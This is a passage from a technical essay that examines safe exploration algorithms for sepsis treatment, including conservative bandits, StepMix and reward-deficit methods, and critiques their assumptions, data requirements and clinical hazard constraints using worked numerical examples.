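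Wu and colleagues show how to learn the baseline's value, $\mu_0$, during the study. If $N_0$ patients have received standard care before patient $t$, the baseline enters the budget as $(N_0-(1-\alpha)t)\,\mu_0$, and the learner replaces $\mu_0$ with its upper confidence bound. This makes the test stricter when more than a share $\alpha$ of the patients have received candidates. Otherwise, the term is not negative and the constraint holds whatever the true $\mu_0$, so the rule of 49 patients needs no estimate of survival under standard care. The regret bound keeps the same form, with a constant of 7 instead of 6. Kazerouni and colleagues give a similar version of CLUCB that also learns the weights from patients on the baseline.

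These versions assume that the unknown value stays fixed, but in a hospital it can change with the season, the staff or a new guideline. Wu and colleagues also analyse candidates whose rewards change arbitrarily, with higher regret, but they keep the baseline's reward constant. DUET and the algorithm in *Prudent-Banker* allow every loss to change over time, including the baseline's, because they compare the learner's loss with what the baseline would have lost in the same rounds. This works only if the baseline keeps trying every option.

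A hospital could instead estimate the baseline from recent patients alone. But with the last 1,000 patients on standard care, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound 3.9 percentage points above the observed rate, more than twice the allowance of 1.6 points. Narrowing the margin to 1.6 points would take about 5,900 patients, which is more than a year's admissions at 100 a week, and survival may drift again in that time.

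### Lower bounds from confounded records

A lower bound of 0.70 reduced the wait from 49 patients to six. If that bound comes from hospital records, hidden differences between patients may have made it too high, in which case the guarantee fails. For example, if the candidate's true survival rate is 50%, treating six patients with standard care and one with the candidate gives 5.3 expected survivors, below the 5.49 the constraint requires. If the learner keeps relying on the false bound, it can give the candidate to 160 of every 1,000 patients. The expected result is 48 more deaths than under standard care, three times the permitted 16.

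New outcomes would eventually reveal the error. If half of the candidate policy's patients survive, the upper bound on its survival rate, using the confidence radius from the earlier table, falls below 0.70 after about 260 patients. By then, about 78 more of those patients would have died than under standard care.

Conservative UCB already avoids this confounding because it computes its bounds on the candidates only from outcomes in its own rounds. In those rounds the algorithm chooses the policy, so a doctor's unrecorded impression of how ill the patient is cannot influence the choice. Records can still help to decide which candidate to try first, since a mistake there wastes part of the budget but does not break the constraint. Without bounds from the records, however, the hospital must wait the full 49 patients. It could shorten the wait by using a bound from the records, lowered to allow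 for a stated amount of confounding, but it cannot determine the right amount from the records.

Confounding can return during the study if doctors override the assigned policy for their sickest patients. A candidate would then look good because the patients most likely to die had left its group. To prevent this, the hospital should count each patient under the policy the learner assigned, even if a doctor overrode it. The bound then describes the candidate with overrides included, and may not hold in a hospital where doctors override it less often.

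## Protecting each patient during exploration

A limit on the total loss across patients can permit a treatment that is certain to kill patient 50, because the 49 patients before her received standard care and left their share of the allowed loss unused. If the limit applies to each patient separately, the learner can't carry over that unused allowance. Two algorithms set limits of this kind. StepMix, by Li and colleagues, limits the expected loss over a patient's whole stay, as judged on admission. The algorithm by Xu and colleagues limits the losses that build up from one decision to the next.

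### How StepMix mixes two policies

StepMix starts with a trusted baseline policy $\pi^b$ and a threshold $\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy $\pi^k$ that it uses for patient $k$ must satisfy

$$V_1^{\pi^k}\ge\gamma\qquad\text{for every patient } k.$$

The tolerance is $\kappa=V_1^{\pi^b}-\gamma$. If 80% of patients survive under the baseline and the threshold is 76%, $\kappa$ is 0.04. The hospital needs to know that the baseline is above the threshold, but not by how much.

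Before each patient, StepMix updates its estimates of the transition probabilities and builds an optimistic policy, which picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound in every state. Using that policy for a whole stay would often be unsafe, so StepMix also considers policies that follow the baseline for the first few decisions and the optimistic policy for the rest. It computes a lower confidence bound on each policy's value, working back from the last decision.

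Suppose a stay has three decisions, like that of the woman with pneumonia, and the bounds are as follows.

| Baseline decisions | Optimistic decisions | Lower bound on survival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 79% |
| 2 | 1 | 77% |
| 1 | 2 | 72% |
| 0 | 3 | 60% |

With a threshold of 76%, two baseline decisions are enough and one is too few. These two policies differ only at the second decision, so StepMix mixes them there. The probability of the optimistic dose at that decision is

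$$\rho=\frac{0.77-0.76}{0.77-0.72}=0.2.$$

The woman gets the baseline dose on admission. At hour four she has a 20% chance of getting the optimistic dose, and at hour eight she gets the optimistic dose. Because the two policies differ at a single decision, the value of the mixture is exactly the weighted average of their values. Its lower bound is 0.8 × 77 + 0.2 × 72 = 76%, which equals the threshold.

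The same rule lets exploration begin without any margin accumulated from earlier patients. Suppose the baseline's lower bound is 79% and the learner has no data on the optimistic dose at the last decision, so the lower bound with that dose is zero. Then $\rho$ is 0.03 / 0.79, and about 4% of patients receive the optimistic dose. As the bounds rise, the optimistic part of the stay extends from the last decision back towards the first. If even the baseline's lower bound is below the threshold because there are still too few data, the patient receives the baseline throughout.

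The guarantee applies to the patient's chance of survival before the random draw. If the draw gives the woman the optimistic dose at hour four, the data support only a 72% chance of survival. EpsMix, a variant in the same paper, draws once on admission and then follows either the baseline or the optimistic policy for the whole stay. In the example, it would pick the optimistic policy for 16% of patients, whose lower bound on survival would be 60%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that under EpsMix the policy a patient receives may fall below the threshold. Both algorithms have the same formal guarantee, but an unlucky draw reduces the lower bound on survival less under StepMix.

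The model starts every stay in the same state, but real patients arrive in different states. The simplest way to include them is to treat admission as a random first step. The threshold then limits only the drop in average survival across all patients. If 5% of patients arrive in deep shock, a policy that lowers their survival by 60 percentage points lowers the average by three, which is within the tolerance of four. A hospital could set a separate threshold for each group of patients, but it would then need a baseline that it knows to be safe in each group.

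### What holding back costs

With $K$ patients, $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ decisions per stay, the regret of StepMix is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most

$$\sqrt{MK}+MS+M\Delta_0\,(1/\kappa^2+S/\kappa),\qquad M=H^3SA,$$

where $M$ reflects the size of the model and $\Delta_0$ is the gap between the baseline and the best policy. The table evaluates each term for 750 states, 25 actions, 20 decisions and 10,000 patients, with a tolerance of 0.04 and a gap of 0.02.

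| Term | What causes the loss | Size in lives |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{MK}$ | learning, even with no safety limit | 1.2 million |
| $MS$ | poor estimates of the transitions early on | 110 billion |
| $M\Delta_0\,(1/\kappa^2+S/\kappa)$ | using the baseline for some or all of a stay | 58 billion |

Giving everyone standard care would lose 200 lives, so the bound is uninformative for a study of this size. But in the bound, the extra regret from caution does not grow with the number of patients, apart from logarithms, because the only term that grows is the same as for the best algorithms without a safety limit. Earlier algorithms for limits on each episode, such as DOPE, have bounds in which the entire regret is multiplied by $1/\kappa$, so the extra regret from caution in those bounds keeps growing as long as the study lasts.

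The loss from holding back stops growing because StepMix can hold back only a limited number of times. Whenever it does, the lower bound on the value of the policy it uses is at most $\gamma$, which is at least $\kappa$ below the baseline's true value. That gap must come from uncertainty, because with perfect knowledge the optimistic decisions would be at least as good as the baseline's. Over $m$ such patients, the gaps add up to at least $\kappa m$. But uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, so its total grows only like $\sqrt m$ plus a nearly constant term. This limits how large $m$ can be, and solving for that limit gives the factor $1/\kappa^2+S/\kappa$.

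Li and colleagues call the result near-optimal. They compare the last term with a lower bound for the weaker limit on total loss, which has the factor $1/(\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0))$. With the numbers above, that factor is 417, while StepMix's is 19,375. Most of the difference comes from $S/\kappa$, which grows with the number of states, so the result is further from the lower bound for a model with hundreds of states.

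With 10,000 patients, StepMix would never leave the baseline policy in this model. Its lower bounds subtract several margins, one of which is $22H^2\beta/n$, where $n$ is the number of earlier patients who received the action in that state at the same point in their stay. The factor $\beta$, about 9,200 here, is a logarithmic term multiplied by the number of states. This margin alone exceeds 1, the highest possible survival, until $n$ passes 81 million. Every lower bound is therefore zero, and no policy reaches the threshold. No patient would be harmed by exploration, but the hospital would learn nothing about new doses.

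### Learning the baseline from records

StepMix needs a baseline that a computer can follow, with a known probability for each dose in each state. A hospital may only have records of what its doctors did. In that case a program can learn a baseline from the records first, using an offline method that picks the actions with the best pessimistic values, and then hand it to StepMix. The learned baseline may be somewhat worse than the doctors' policy, so the theorem reserves half of the tolerance for this error. The safety guarantee and the form of the regret bound survive if the number of recorded stays is of order

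$$\frac{H^5SA}{\bar\kappa^2},\qquad \bar\kappa=\frac{V_1^{\mu}-\gamma}{2},$$

where $\mu$ is the doctors' policy. With 80% survival and a threshold of 76%, $\bar\kappa$ is 0.02, and the formula gives 150 trillion stays before constants and logarithms.

The theorem also assumes that doctors follow a policy that depends only on the recorded state, a problem that more records would not fix. Liu and colleagues point out that an estimated clinician policy draws doses at random, with the frequencies that doctors used in each state. If doctors know more about the patient than the record shows, their choices within a state are better than random ones. A program that copies the frequencies would then do worse than the doctors, and the theorem would not show this. The records must also come from the setting where the learner will work. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025) warns that MIMIC-III, which many sepsis studies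 still use, may no longer reflect current practice.

A hospital could leave the baseline decisions to its own doctors. They could then still use what they see at the bedside, although StepMix would have to estimate lower bounds for their care from the recorded states.

### The reward deficit

Xu and colleagues count losses during the stay instead of estimating them on admission. Let $\bar\pi^k$ be the baseline at the time of patient $k$. When she is in state $s_\tau$, her outlook is $V_\tau^{\bar\pi^k}(s_\tau)$ if the baseline takes over at once. It is $Q_\tau^{\bar\pi^k}(s_\tau,a_\tau)$ if she first receives dose $a_\tau$ and the baseline takes over afterwards. The difference is the cost of that one departure from the baseline. The reward deficit adds up these costs, and it must stay within the exploration budget $\eta$:

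$$z_t^*=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\max\left\{V_\tau^{\bar\pi^k}(s_\tau)-Q_\tau^{\bar\pi^k}(s_\tau,a_\tau),\,0\right\}\le\eta.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this has to hold for every patient and after every decision.

Suppose the budget is eight percentage points of survival, and a patient's first three doses lower her chance of survival by three, two and one points relative to the baseline's doses. Her deficit is then six points. If her fourth dose is better than the baseline's, the deficit stays at six, because the maximum with zero prevents later gains from offsetting earlier losses.

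Without that maximum, the expected sum over a whole stay would equal the difference in value between the baseline and the learner's policy, which is the kind of loss StepMix limits. The deficit is stricter because it applies to the course a patient's illness actually takes. StepMix can allow the policy that orders two litres of fluid for patients whose lungs are already full of it, as long as few patients reach that state. Once a patient is in that state, the deficit includes the full error, so if the two litres lower her chance of survival by 30 points, they exceed a budget of eight.

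The algorithm also re-estimates the baseline after every patient, using all the data so far, instead of keeping it fixed. The baseline therefore rises as the learner discovers better treatment. With a fixed baseline of 80% survival and a tolerance of four points, a learner could go on using a policy with 76% survival after finding one with 85%. Re-estimating the baseline prevents this. But the constraint does not compare policies with standard care, and a baseline estimated from little data may be much worse than standard care. A hospital would need to keep standard care as the baseline until it could establish from the data that the estimated one was at least as good.

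### Optimistic and pessimistic estimates

The learner doesn't know $V$ or $Q$, so it works with bounds. It estimates the transitions and rewards from past patients and attaches a margin, or bonus, to each pair of state and action:

$$b(s,a)=4H\sqrt{\frac{SL}{n(s,a)}},\qquad L=\ln\frac{5SAHN}{\delta}.$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of times patients in state $s$ received action $a$, and $N$ is the total number of patients. The learner makes three calculations with the same model, working back from the last decision.

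| Calculation | Treatment of the bonus | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic policy $\hat\pi$ | added; best action in each state | explores |
| Baseline $\bar\pi$ and lower estimates $\bar Q$ | subtracted; best action in each state | takes over; gives a low estimate for each dose |
| Upper estimates $\hat V$ for the baseline | added; the baseline's own action | gives a high estimate of the baseline outlook |

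The optimistic policy comes from UCBVI, a standard algorithm that applies UCB to Markov decision processes. After each exploratory dose, the learner adds $\hat V(s)-\bar Q(s,a)$ to its estimate of the deficit. This subtracts a low estimate from a high one, so it overstates the deficit from that dose as long as the bounds hold. Once the estimated deficit exceeds $\eta/2$, the learner follows the baseline instead of the optimistic policy for the rest of the stay. The other half of the budget covers the dose that pushes the estimate past $\eta/2$, since the learner adds a dose's deficit only after choosing the dose.

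### Two patients and one stitched stay

The next table shows two invented patients with a budget of eight points, so the override takes effect when the estimated deficit exceeds four. The numbers in the third column are arbitrary labels for states.

| Patient | Decision | State | Policy in control | Cost added | Estimated deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | optimistic | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 88 | optimistic | 3 | 5 |
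| 1 | 3 onwards | 305 | baseline | – | over the limit |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 12, 40, 97 | baseline | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 305 | optimistic | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 310 | optimistic | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 71 | optimistic | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 onwards | 144 | baseline | – | over the limit |

The first patient reaches state 305 just as her budget runs out. The learner records 305 as the target state and treats her with the baseline from there. The second patient starts on the baseline. When she reaches state 305, the learner resumes the optimistic policy with a fresh budget. If she had never reached that state, she would have received the baseline throughout, and the learner would have tried again with the next patient.

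Joined together, the exploratory pieces run through states 12, 88, 305, 310 and 71, and the next target is state 144. The learner keeps the same optimistic policy until it has collected 20 exploratory decisions. It then treats them as one complete exploratory stay, which Xu and colleagues call a meta-episode, and computes a new optimistic policy. Several patients share the risk of that stay, and none exceeds her own budget.

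The joined record is a valid substitute for a real stay only if the state includes everything that matters about a patient's past. Suppose the first patient reached state 305 after one litre of fluid and the second after four. More fluid could help the first and harm the second, and the joined record would then not represent any real patient. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about two patients with identical measurements, only one of whom has been treated. They include the previous 12 hours of fluids and vasopressors in their state definitions, which makes patients in the same state more alike. But finer distinctions can require more states, which leaves fewer observations in each.

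### Why exploring only at the start fails

A simpler design would explore from admission until the budget ran out and then switch to the baseline, with no stitching. Suppose two unusual doses at the start of a stay each lose three points if the baseline follows, but a third unusual dose right after them would make the whole sequence two points better than the baseline. The learner gives the first two doses, reaches a deficit of six points, and switches to the baseline before giving the third.

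It therefore never observes the effect of the third dose. With no data to correct its optimistic estimate of that effect, it begins the next stay in the same way and stops at the same point. Every patient is six points worse off than under the baseline and eight points worse off than under the full sequence. The regret grows linearly, from 800 lives after 10,000 patients to 8,000 after 100,000, so the average loss per patient never falls.

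Stitching solves the problem if a later patient treated by the baseline reaches the state before the third dose. If only the two unusual doses lead to that state, no patient treated by the baseline will reach it. The regret proof therefore has to assume that patients can reach every state under any policy. StepMix avoids this problem by adding optimistic decisions at the end of the stay first, where no later choices complicate the estimate.

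### The safety and regret theorems

Xu and colleagues make two assumptions. The first concerns reachability: under any policy, the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most $H/2$ decisions. The second concerns single doses, and requires that for every policy $\pi$, state $s$ and action $a$,

$$V_t^{\pi}(s)-Q_t^{\pi}(s,a)\le\frac{\eta}{2}.$$

In other words, no single dose costs more than half the budget, whatever policy follows it.

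The safety theorem states that the true deficit stays within $\eta$ for every patient after every decision, as long as the confidence bounds hold. The proof first shows, working backward from the end of the stay, that $\hat V$ is never too low and $\bar Q$ is never too high, so the estimated deficit is at least as large as the true one. An exploratory dose is allowed only while the estimate is at most $\eta/2$, so the true deficit before the dose is also at most $\eta/2$. By assumption, the dose adds at most another $\eta/2$, and baseline doses add nothing. The published proof applies this assumption to the estimated deficit, which can increase by more than $\eta/2$ when data are scarce. The theorem still holds because the argument works for the true deficit.

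The regret theorem bounds the expected regret over $N$ patients by

$$20HL\sqrt{SAHN}+250H^2S^2AL^2+\frac{960H^3S}{\eta}\sqrt{2ALHN},$$

with a slightly larger logarithm $L$ than before. The stitched stays follow the same probabilities as ordinary stays under UCBVI, so the usual UCBVI analysis gives the first two terms. The third covers the extra patients whom the learner needs to complete each stitched stay.

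The proof counts those patients in three groups. Some explore for at least a quarter of the stay, and four of them are enough to finish a meta-episode. Others don't reach the target state in the first three quarters of the stay. Since the expected time to reach it is at most half a stay, the chance of missing it is at most two in three, and a long run of misses is unlikely. The remaining patients use up their budgets. Each accounts for at least $\eta/2$ of deficit, while the total estimated deficit grows only with the square root of the number of patients, because the bonuses shrink. The number of patients who use up their budgets therefore grows at the same rate, and the average regret per patient tends to zero.

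This protection multiplies the regret by a factor that depends on the size of the model. The paper calls the increase negligible because the factor doesn't depend on the length of the study. But with 750 states, 20 decisions and a budget of 0.08, the third term is more than 1.5 million times the first.

### Death, discharge and fatal doses

Death and discharge violate the reachability assumption because no patient goes from either to another state. Liu and colleagues end every episode in one of the two, as does *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024), a simulator built from about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients. Those patients' records average 13 decisions per stay, so many stays end well before the 20th decision.

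The assumption fails even if we set aside death and discharge. If the expected time to reach a given state is at most ten decisions, a patient has at least an even chance of reaching it within 20. With 750 states, the patient would visit about 375 of them on average in a stay of 20 decisions, which is impossible. The assumption can hold for at most 11 states at this length of stay. A model with 750 states would need stays of about 1,500 decisions, or 250 days in intensive care.

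This failure affects learning but not the safety theorem, because a patient who never reaches the target stays on the baseline. In practice, exploration becomes very slow. If patients spread evenly over 750 states and each visited 13 of them, about one in 57 would pass through a given target. If each patient contributed one exploratory decision, a stitched stay of 13 decisions would take nearly 700 patients, and 10,000 patients would yield about 15 such stays. A hospital could drop a target after a set number of failures and treat death or discharge as the end of a stitched stay, but the published regret bound would not cover the altered algorithm.

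The limit on single doses is more dangerous to get wrong. With a budget of eight points, the assumption is that no dose in any state lowers survival by more than four. The 25 actions include giving two litres or more of fluid to a patient with flooded lungs and giving no vasopressor to a patient in deep shock. If a patient has an 80% chance of survival and a dose is certain to kill her, it lowers her survival by 80 points. Allowing for that dose would require a budget of at least 160 points, although survival can fall by at most 100. With any smaller budget, the method assumes that no such dose exists.

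The algorithm also does not check the assumption. A patient who begins her stay as the explorer has a deficit of zero, so she receives the optimistic dose no matter how low its pessimistic estimate is. The same happens when a later patient reaches the target state. The learner adds the estimated loss to the patient's deficit only after the dose, so the override can protect her only from further doses.

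A safer version would calculate the new deficit before giving the dose and refuse any dose that would raise the deficit above $\eta$. Its safety would follow from the confidence bounds, without an assumption about the worst dose. But a dose with few observations has a very low pessimistic estimate, so it would fail the test. The published algorithm can try such a dose only because it assumes in advance that the dose is fairly harmless.

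Removing doses that doctors rarely use makes the assumption more plausible. Choudhary and colleagues treat a dose as available in a state only if it passes a threshold of 20 uses there, and their simulator replaces any other dose with an average of the available ones. As a result, choosing at random gives 78% survival, the same as their estimate for the clinicians' policy. The simulator is designed so that reckless choices do little harm. A learner that treats real patients would need the same restriction in its own list of actions, because nothing would replace a dangerous dose with an average one before the patient received it.

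### 320,000 observations of one dose in one state

The safety theorem also depends on the bonus, and the bonus is useful only when it is smaller than the quantity it describes. In the paper's model each decision can earn up to 1, so the largest possible return is $H$. The bonus falls below it when

$$4H\sqrt{\frac{SL}{n}}<H,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n>16SL.$$

With 750 states, 25 actions, 20 decisions, 10,000 patients and $\delta=0.05$, $L$ is the natural logarithm of $3.75\times10^{11}$, or 26.65. The condition becomes

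$$n>16\times750\times26.65\approx320{,}000.$$

The learner needs about 320,000 observations of one dose in one state before the bonus rules anything out. If survival is the only reward, the largest return is 1 instead of 20. The published bonus would then require 128 million observations, but adapting the proof to this case reduces the bonus to $4\sqrt{SL/n}$, which brings the number back to about 320,000.

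A study of 10,000 patients with 20 decisions each produces 200,000 observations. Even if every patient were always in the same state and always received the same dose, the bonus would stay above the largest return, because bringing it down to that level takes 320,000 observations of a single pair of state and dose. Old records don't contain enough data either. The MIMIC-III cohort of Liu and colleagues has 335,703 transitions, barely enough for one pair, and a model of this size has 18,750 pairs. If the transitions were spread evenly, each pair would have about 18 observations, and the bonus on the survival scale would be about 134, for a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. Bringing every pair to 320,000 observations would take 300 million patients with 20 decisions each.

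Using 20 decisions per patient is typical of this field. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), which repeated the AI Clinician's cohort selection and found 20,090 admissions, also used four-hour steps and at most 20 per patient. Shorter steps produce more observations without adding patients. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) divided a similar cohort of 20,587 admissions into 984,010 one-hour steps, which is still only about 52 observations per pair. Consecutive hours of one patient's stay also carry much less information than the same number of hours from different patients.

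The bound starts to be informative only when the bonus falls below 1, but the override in the example acts at four percentage points. The learner would need 200 million observations of one pair for the bonus to fall that low, even in the version for survival.

Part of this comes from a loose bound. The factor $S$ appears because the proof bounds the error in all 750 transition probabilities together, and sharper methods can avoid it. Without that factor, the bonus for survival would fall below 1 after about 430 observations and below four points after 270,000. Using 200 states, as Liu's group did, lowers the figure of 320,000 to 81,000, but coarser states mix patients of different severity, which brings back confounding.

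Experiments suggest that better proofs alone won't solve the problem. Choudhary and colleagues ran five common learning algorithms on the ICU-Sepsis simulator without a safety limit or these bonuses. The algorithms took 105,000 to 387,000 simulated patients to settle on a policy, and the slowest was one of the two that came closest to the best possible survival.

With so few data, both algorithms in this section fail. StepMix gives every patient the baseline and so learns nothing about other doses. The algorithm of Xu and colleagues keeps exploring, because it counts a dose's estimated deficit only after giving the dose. The first optimistic dose pushes a patient's estimated deficit far above $\eta/2$ and the algorithm switches to the baseline, so each patient receives at most one exploratory dose. But the bonuses are so much larger than any difference in survival that the optimistic policy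 mostly favours the doses with the fewest observations, and nothing in the algorithm prevents it from giving a fatal one.

The pessimistic baseline, by contrast, favours doses with many observations because their bonuses are smaller, so it will often resemble what doctors usually do. That is reassuring for the patients who receive it, but it does not show the hospital which common dose works best.

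### What a hospital could still use

The reward deficit is a sensible way to define harm to one patient, even when the theorem that limits it gives no useful guarantee. A hospital could replace the bonuses with narrower margins, for example from the bootstrap, and still add up the estimated losses without subtracting later gains, then return control to the doctors once the total reached a limit. It should check the limit before each dose rather than after it. This rule would have no formal guarantee and its safety would depend on the quality of the estimates, so the hospital would have to test it in simulation and under supervision.

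A study can also split an exploratory treatment plan among several patients without exact stitching. It could allow each patient one departure from standard care, vary the timing across patients, and compare the outcomes. No patient would then spend a whole stay under an untested policy. The study would miss benefits that appear only when two or more changes are combined, such as less fluid followed by earlier norepinephrine, unless it tested the combination as a single option.

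Narrow questions can be answered with far fewer patients. Suppose a hospital changes one decision for one well-defined group and leaves the rest of the stay to its doctors. If it knows survival under standard care, Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided 95% margin of four percentage points after about 940 patients, provided the hospital examines the results only once. The general method needs 200 million observations of a single pair for a margin of the same width, because its bounds must hold for all 18,750 pairs throughout the study.

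The data can't yet protect the first of those 940 patients. Before she receives the new dose, someone must have reason to believe it can't harm her by more than the permitted four points. That reason can come from earlier trials, physiology or long use of similar doses. An algorithm that starts without this knowledge can either keep her on standard care or assume the dose is safe enough to try.

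## Clinical limits on doses, vital signs and the risk of harm

Doctors already know that some doses are dangerous. A hospital can build this knowledge into an algorithm by forbidding certain doses, setting limits on vital signs or capping the chance of harm, so researchers don't have to rediscover the dangers on their own patients.

A limit on average survival does not have the same effect, because a rare but deadly error, such as withholding both drugs from a patient with very low blood pressure, barely changes the average. The learner would also be slow to find the error, because if it affects one patient in 200, a study of 10,000 patients includes only about 50 cases. An intensive care doctor could point it out before the study began.

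### Four hazards in old records

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) describe the AI Clinician's safety review in detail in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They defined four hazards, based on expert opinion and the medical literature, and counted how often doctors had made the corresponding unsafe decisions at 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III. In the table, MAP (mean arterial pressure) and CVP (central venous pressure, a rough sign of how full the circulation is) are in mmHg.

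| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition occurred | Doctors made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP below 55 | no vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| MAP above 95 | vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| MAP 55 or below, CVP 5 or below | no fluid | 661 | 54% |
| MAP 75 or above, CVP 15 or above, more than 10 litres of surplus fluid | more than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 37% |

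The woman with pneumonia had a pressure of 54 on admission, so leaving her untreated would have been unsafe. At hour four her pressure was 61, still below the guideline's target of 65, but none of the four rules would have required treatment.

Doctors made one of the unsafe decisions at 21,489 points in the records, or 2.2% of the total. The original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079 points in the same records. Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 from the reward for every unsafe decision in the training data and retrained the program. The retrained version still recommended an unsafe decision at 18,929 points, 12% fewer than the doctors.

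The program would still choose an unsafe dose if it estimated that the advantage outweighed the 30-point penalty, which would equal 15 percentage points of survival if the 2018 reward scale still applied. Festor and colleagues set the penalty by trial and error, at a level high enough to change the policy, so it does not reflect a judgement of how harmful each act is.

They conclude that the change did not substantially reduce performance. The estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, partly because the new reward includes the penalties, while the clinicians' policy scored 0. But on the 2018 scale, 99.5 would mean that almost no patient dies. That is implausible, so these estimates cannot be used to judge how much the extra safety reduced performance.

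A hospital could instead remove the unsafe doses from the program's options when the condition holds. The count would then be zero, but any mistake in the rules would affect patients directly. Doctors left more than half of the very low blood pressures untreated, more often when the patient had little organ failure and low lactate. They may have been tolerating low readings in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and a strict rule would force treatment on those patients. Some of the other untreated patients were probably dying, despite efforts to exclude dying patients from the data. A ban on high vasopressor doses at high blood pressure could also block necessary treatment, since some patients with bleeding around the brain need an unusually high pressure.

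Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison with doctors over a range of blood pressure thresholds. The AI Clinician made fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors did for every hazard except the one involving low CVP, where the difference was not statistically significant. They did not examine whether patients fared worse after unsafe decisions, so the study does not show where the thresholds should be. The list of hazards is also incomplete. A policy that orders two litres of fluid for a patient with fluid in the lungs would break a rule only if the patient also had adequate blood pressure, a high CVP and more than 10 litres of surplus fluid. Festor and colleagues say that a full system should cover hazards such as fluid in the lungs and heart failure.

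### Abrupt changes in vasopressor dose

An otherwise acceptable dose can be dangerous if it differs too much from the previous one. Norepinephrine acts and wears off within minutes, so a sudden cut can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden increase can raise it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) measured how often a program similar to the AI Clinician would make the abrupt changes that Habli and colleagues warned about.

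The five vasopressor levels had median doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 µg/kg/min, so the largest possible jump was between 0 and 0.786. Among 2,160 test patients from MIMIC-III, doctors made that jump in 57 (2.6%), while the learned policy would have made it in 756 (35%).

Jia and colleagues then included the change from the previous dose in the patient's state and added a penalty to the training formula for any change above 0.75. The retrained policy made the largest jump in 170 patients, or 7.9%, a reduction of 77.5% but still three times the doctors' rate.

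The penalty does not apply to a drop from the highest dose level to the lowest non-zero level, which removes 95% of the drug, because the change of 0.746 is just under the threshold. The penalty also depends only on which dose ranks highest. Small adjustments to the neural network usually don't change that, so the penalty as written would have little effect under standard training methods. The additional information in the state may explain most of the improvement.

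The smoother policy had an estimated value of 8.07, down from 10.9, compared with 7.16 for the doctors, so about three quarters of the expected gain was lost. But the estimates come from a model of the same historical records, so it is unclear whether patients would do worse under the smoother policy than under the original one.

The limit of 0.75 comes from how researchers grouped the doses, and there is no evidence that harm begins at that value. Enforced strictly, it could endanger a patient who collapses suddenly. If each step lasts four hours, as in the AI Clinician, the program could not go from no vasopressor to the highest level in one step, and the patient might have to wait four hours for an adequate dose. The data do not show how quickly the dose changed within a step. A rise from 0 to 0.786 over four hours may have been gradual, whereas a smaller rise within a minute could be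 dangerous. A limit on the change per minute would reflect the risk better.

### Staying close to recorded treatment

Hand-written rules cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. A policy can also be kept close to the patient states and doses in hospital records, where there is at least some evidence of what happens next. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, combine this idea with limits on vital signs. Their method, OGSRL, looks for a policy $\pi$ that solves

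$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_g^\pi\le\bar c_g\quad\text{and}\quad V_{c_j}^\pi\le\bar c_j\ \text{ for each } j.$$

Here $V_r^\pi$ is the expected total reward, which is higher when organ failure is milder. The function $g$ is 1 if the patient's state and dose together are unlike any common combination in the records, and 0 otherwise, so $V_g^\pi$ is the expected number of such steps, with later steps counting for less. The costs $c_j$ concern oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram an hour.

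To calculate $g$, the program estimates how many similar cases surround each combination of state and dose and rejects the combinations with the fewest. The researchers decide what share of the recorded cases to reject. Checking the states as well as the doses matters because a series of ordinary doses can take a simulated patient into a condition that no recorded patient was in, and predictions from that point on are unreliable.

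Yan and colleagues used 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. The table compares training with and without each limit. Agreement is the share of decisions in which the policy chose a dose close to the doctor's.

| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Simulated mortality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | 6.32% | 73.5 |
| No limits | almost 0% | not available | 7.4 |
| Limits on oxygen and urine only | almost 0% | not available | 7.7 |
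| Limit on unfamiliar cases only | 57% | 2.32% | 112.3 |
| Both kinds of limit (OGSRL) | 55% | 1.38% | 111.0 |

The limit on unfamiliar cases accounted for most of the effect. Without it, the policies chose treatments very unlike any that doctors give, even when training included limits on oxygen levels and urine output.

Yan and colleagues report a 78% reduction in mortality, from 6.32% to 1.38%. This is an off-policy estimate, and no patient was treated by the policy. They simulated each patient's course by looking up similar cases in the records, and they used the same kind of model to train the policy. Training can therefore exploit errors in the model, and an evaluation with a similar model may not reveal them. The 13 features that describe a patient include neither blood pressure nor lactate, so the policy chooses vasopressor doses without data on the blood pressure that the drug is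 supposed to raise.

Yan and colleagues based the oxygen and urine limits on recognised clinical thresholds from guidelines. However, both limits apply to an average over simulated patients, so a policy can satisfy them even if some patients have low oxygen for long periods. The urine limit could also encourage the wrong treatment, since a policy may give more fluid even when congested veins are causing the low output. One of the paper's measures counts any increase in treatment as appropriate when oxygen or urine is too low.

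A dose can be close to those in the records and still be unsafe. Doctors gave large volumes of fluid in 37% of the cases where Festor and colleagues considered it hazardous, so a program could classify this decision as familiar. Yan and colleagues added the limits on vital signs partly because the records may contain unsafe treatment. But a patient with an unusual condition may need an unusual dose, and a method that rejects the rarest cases can steer the policy away from that dose.

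### Checks during treatment

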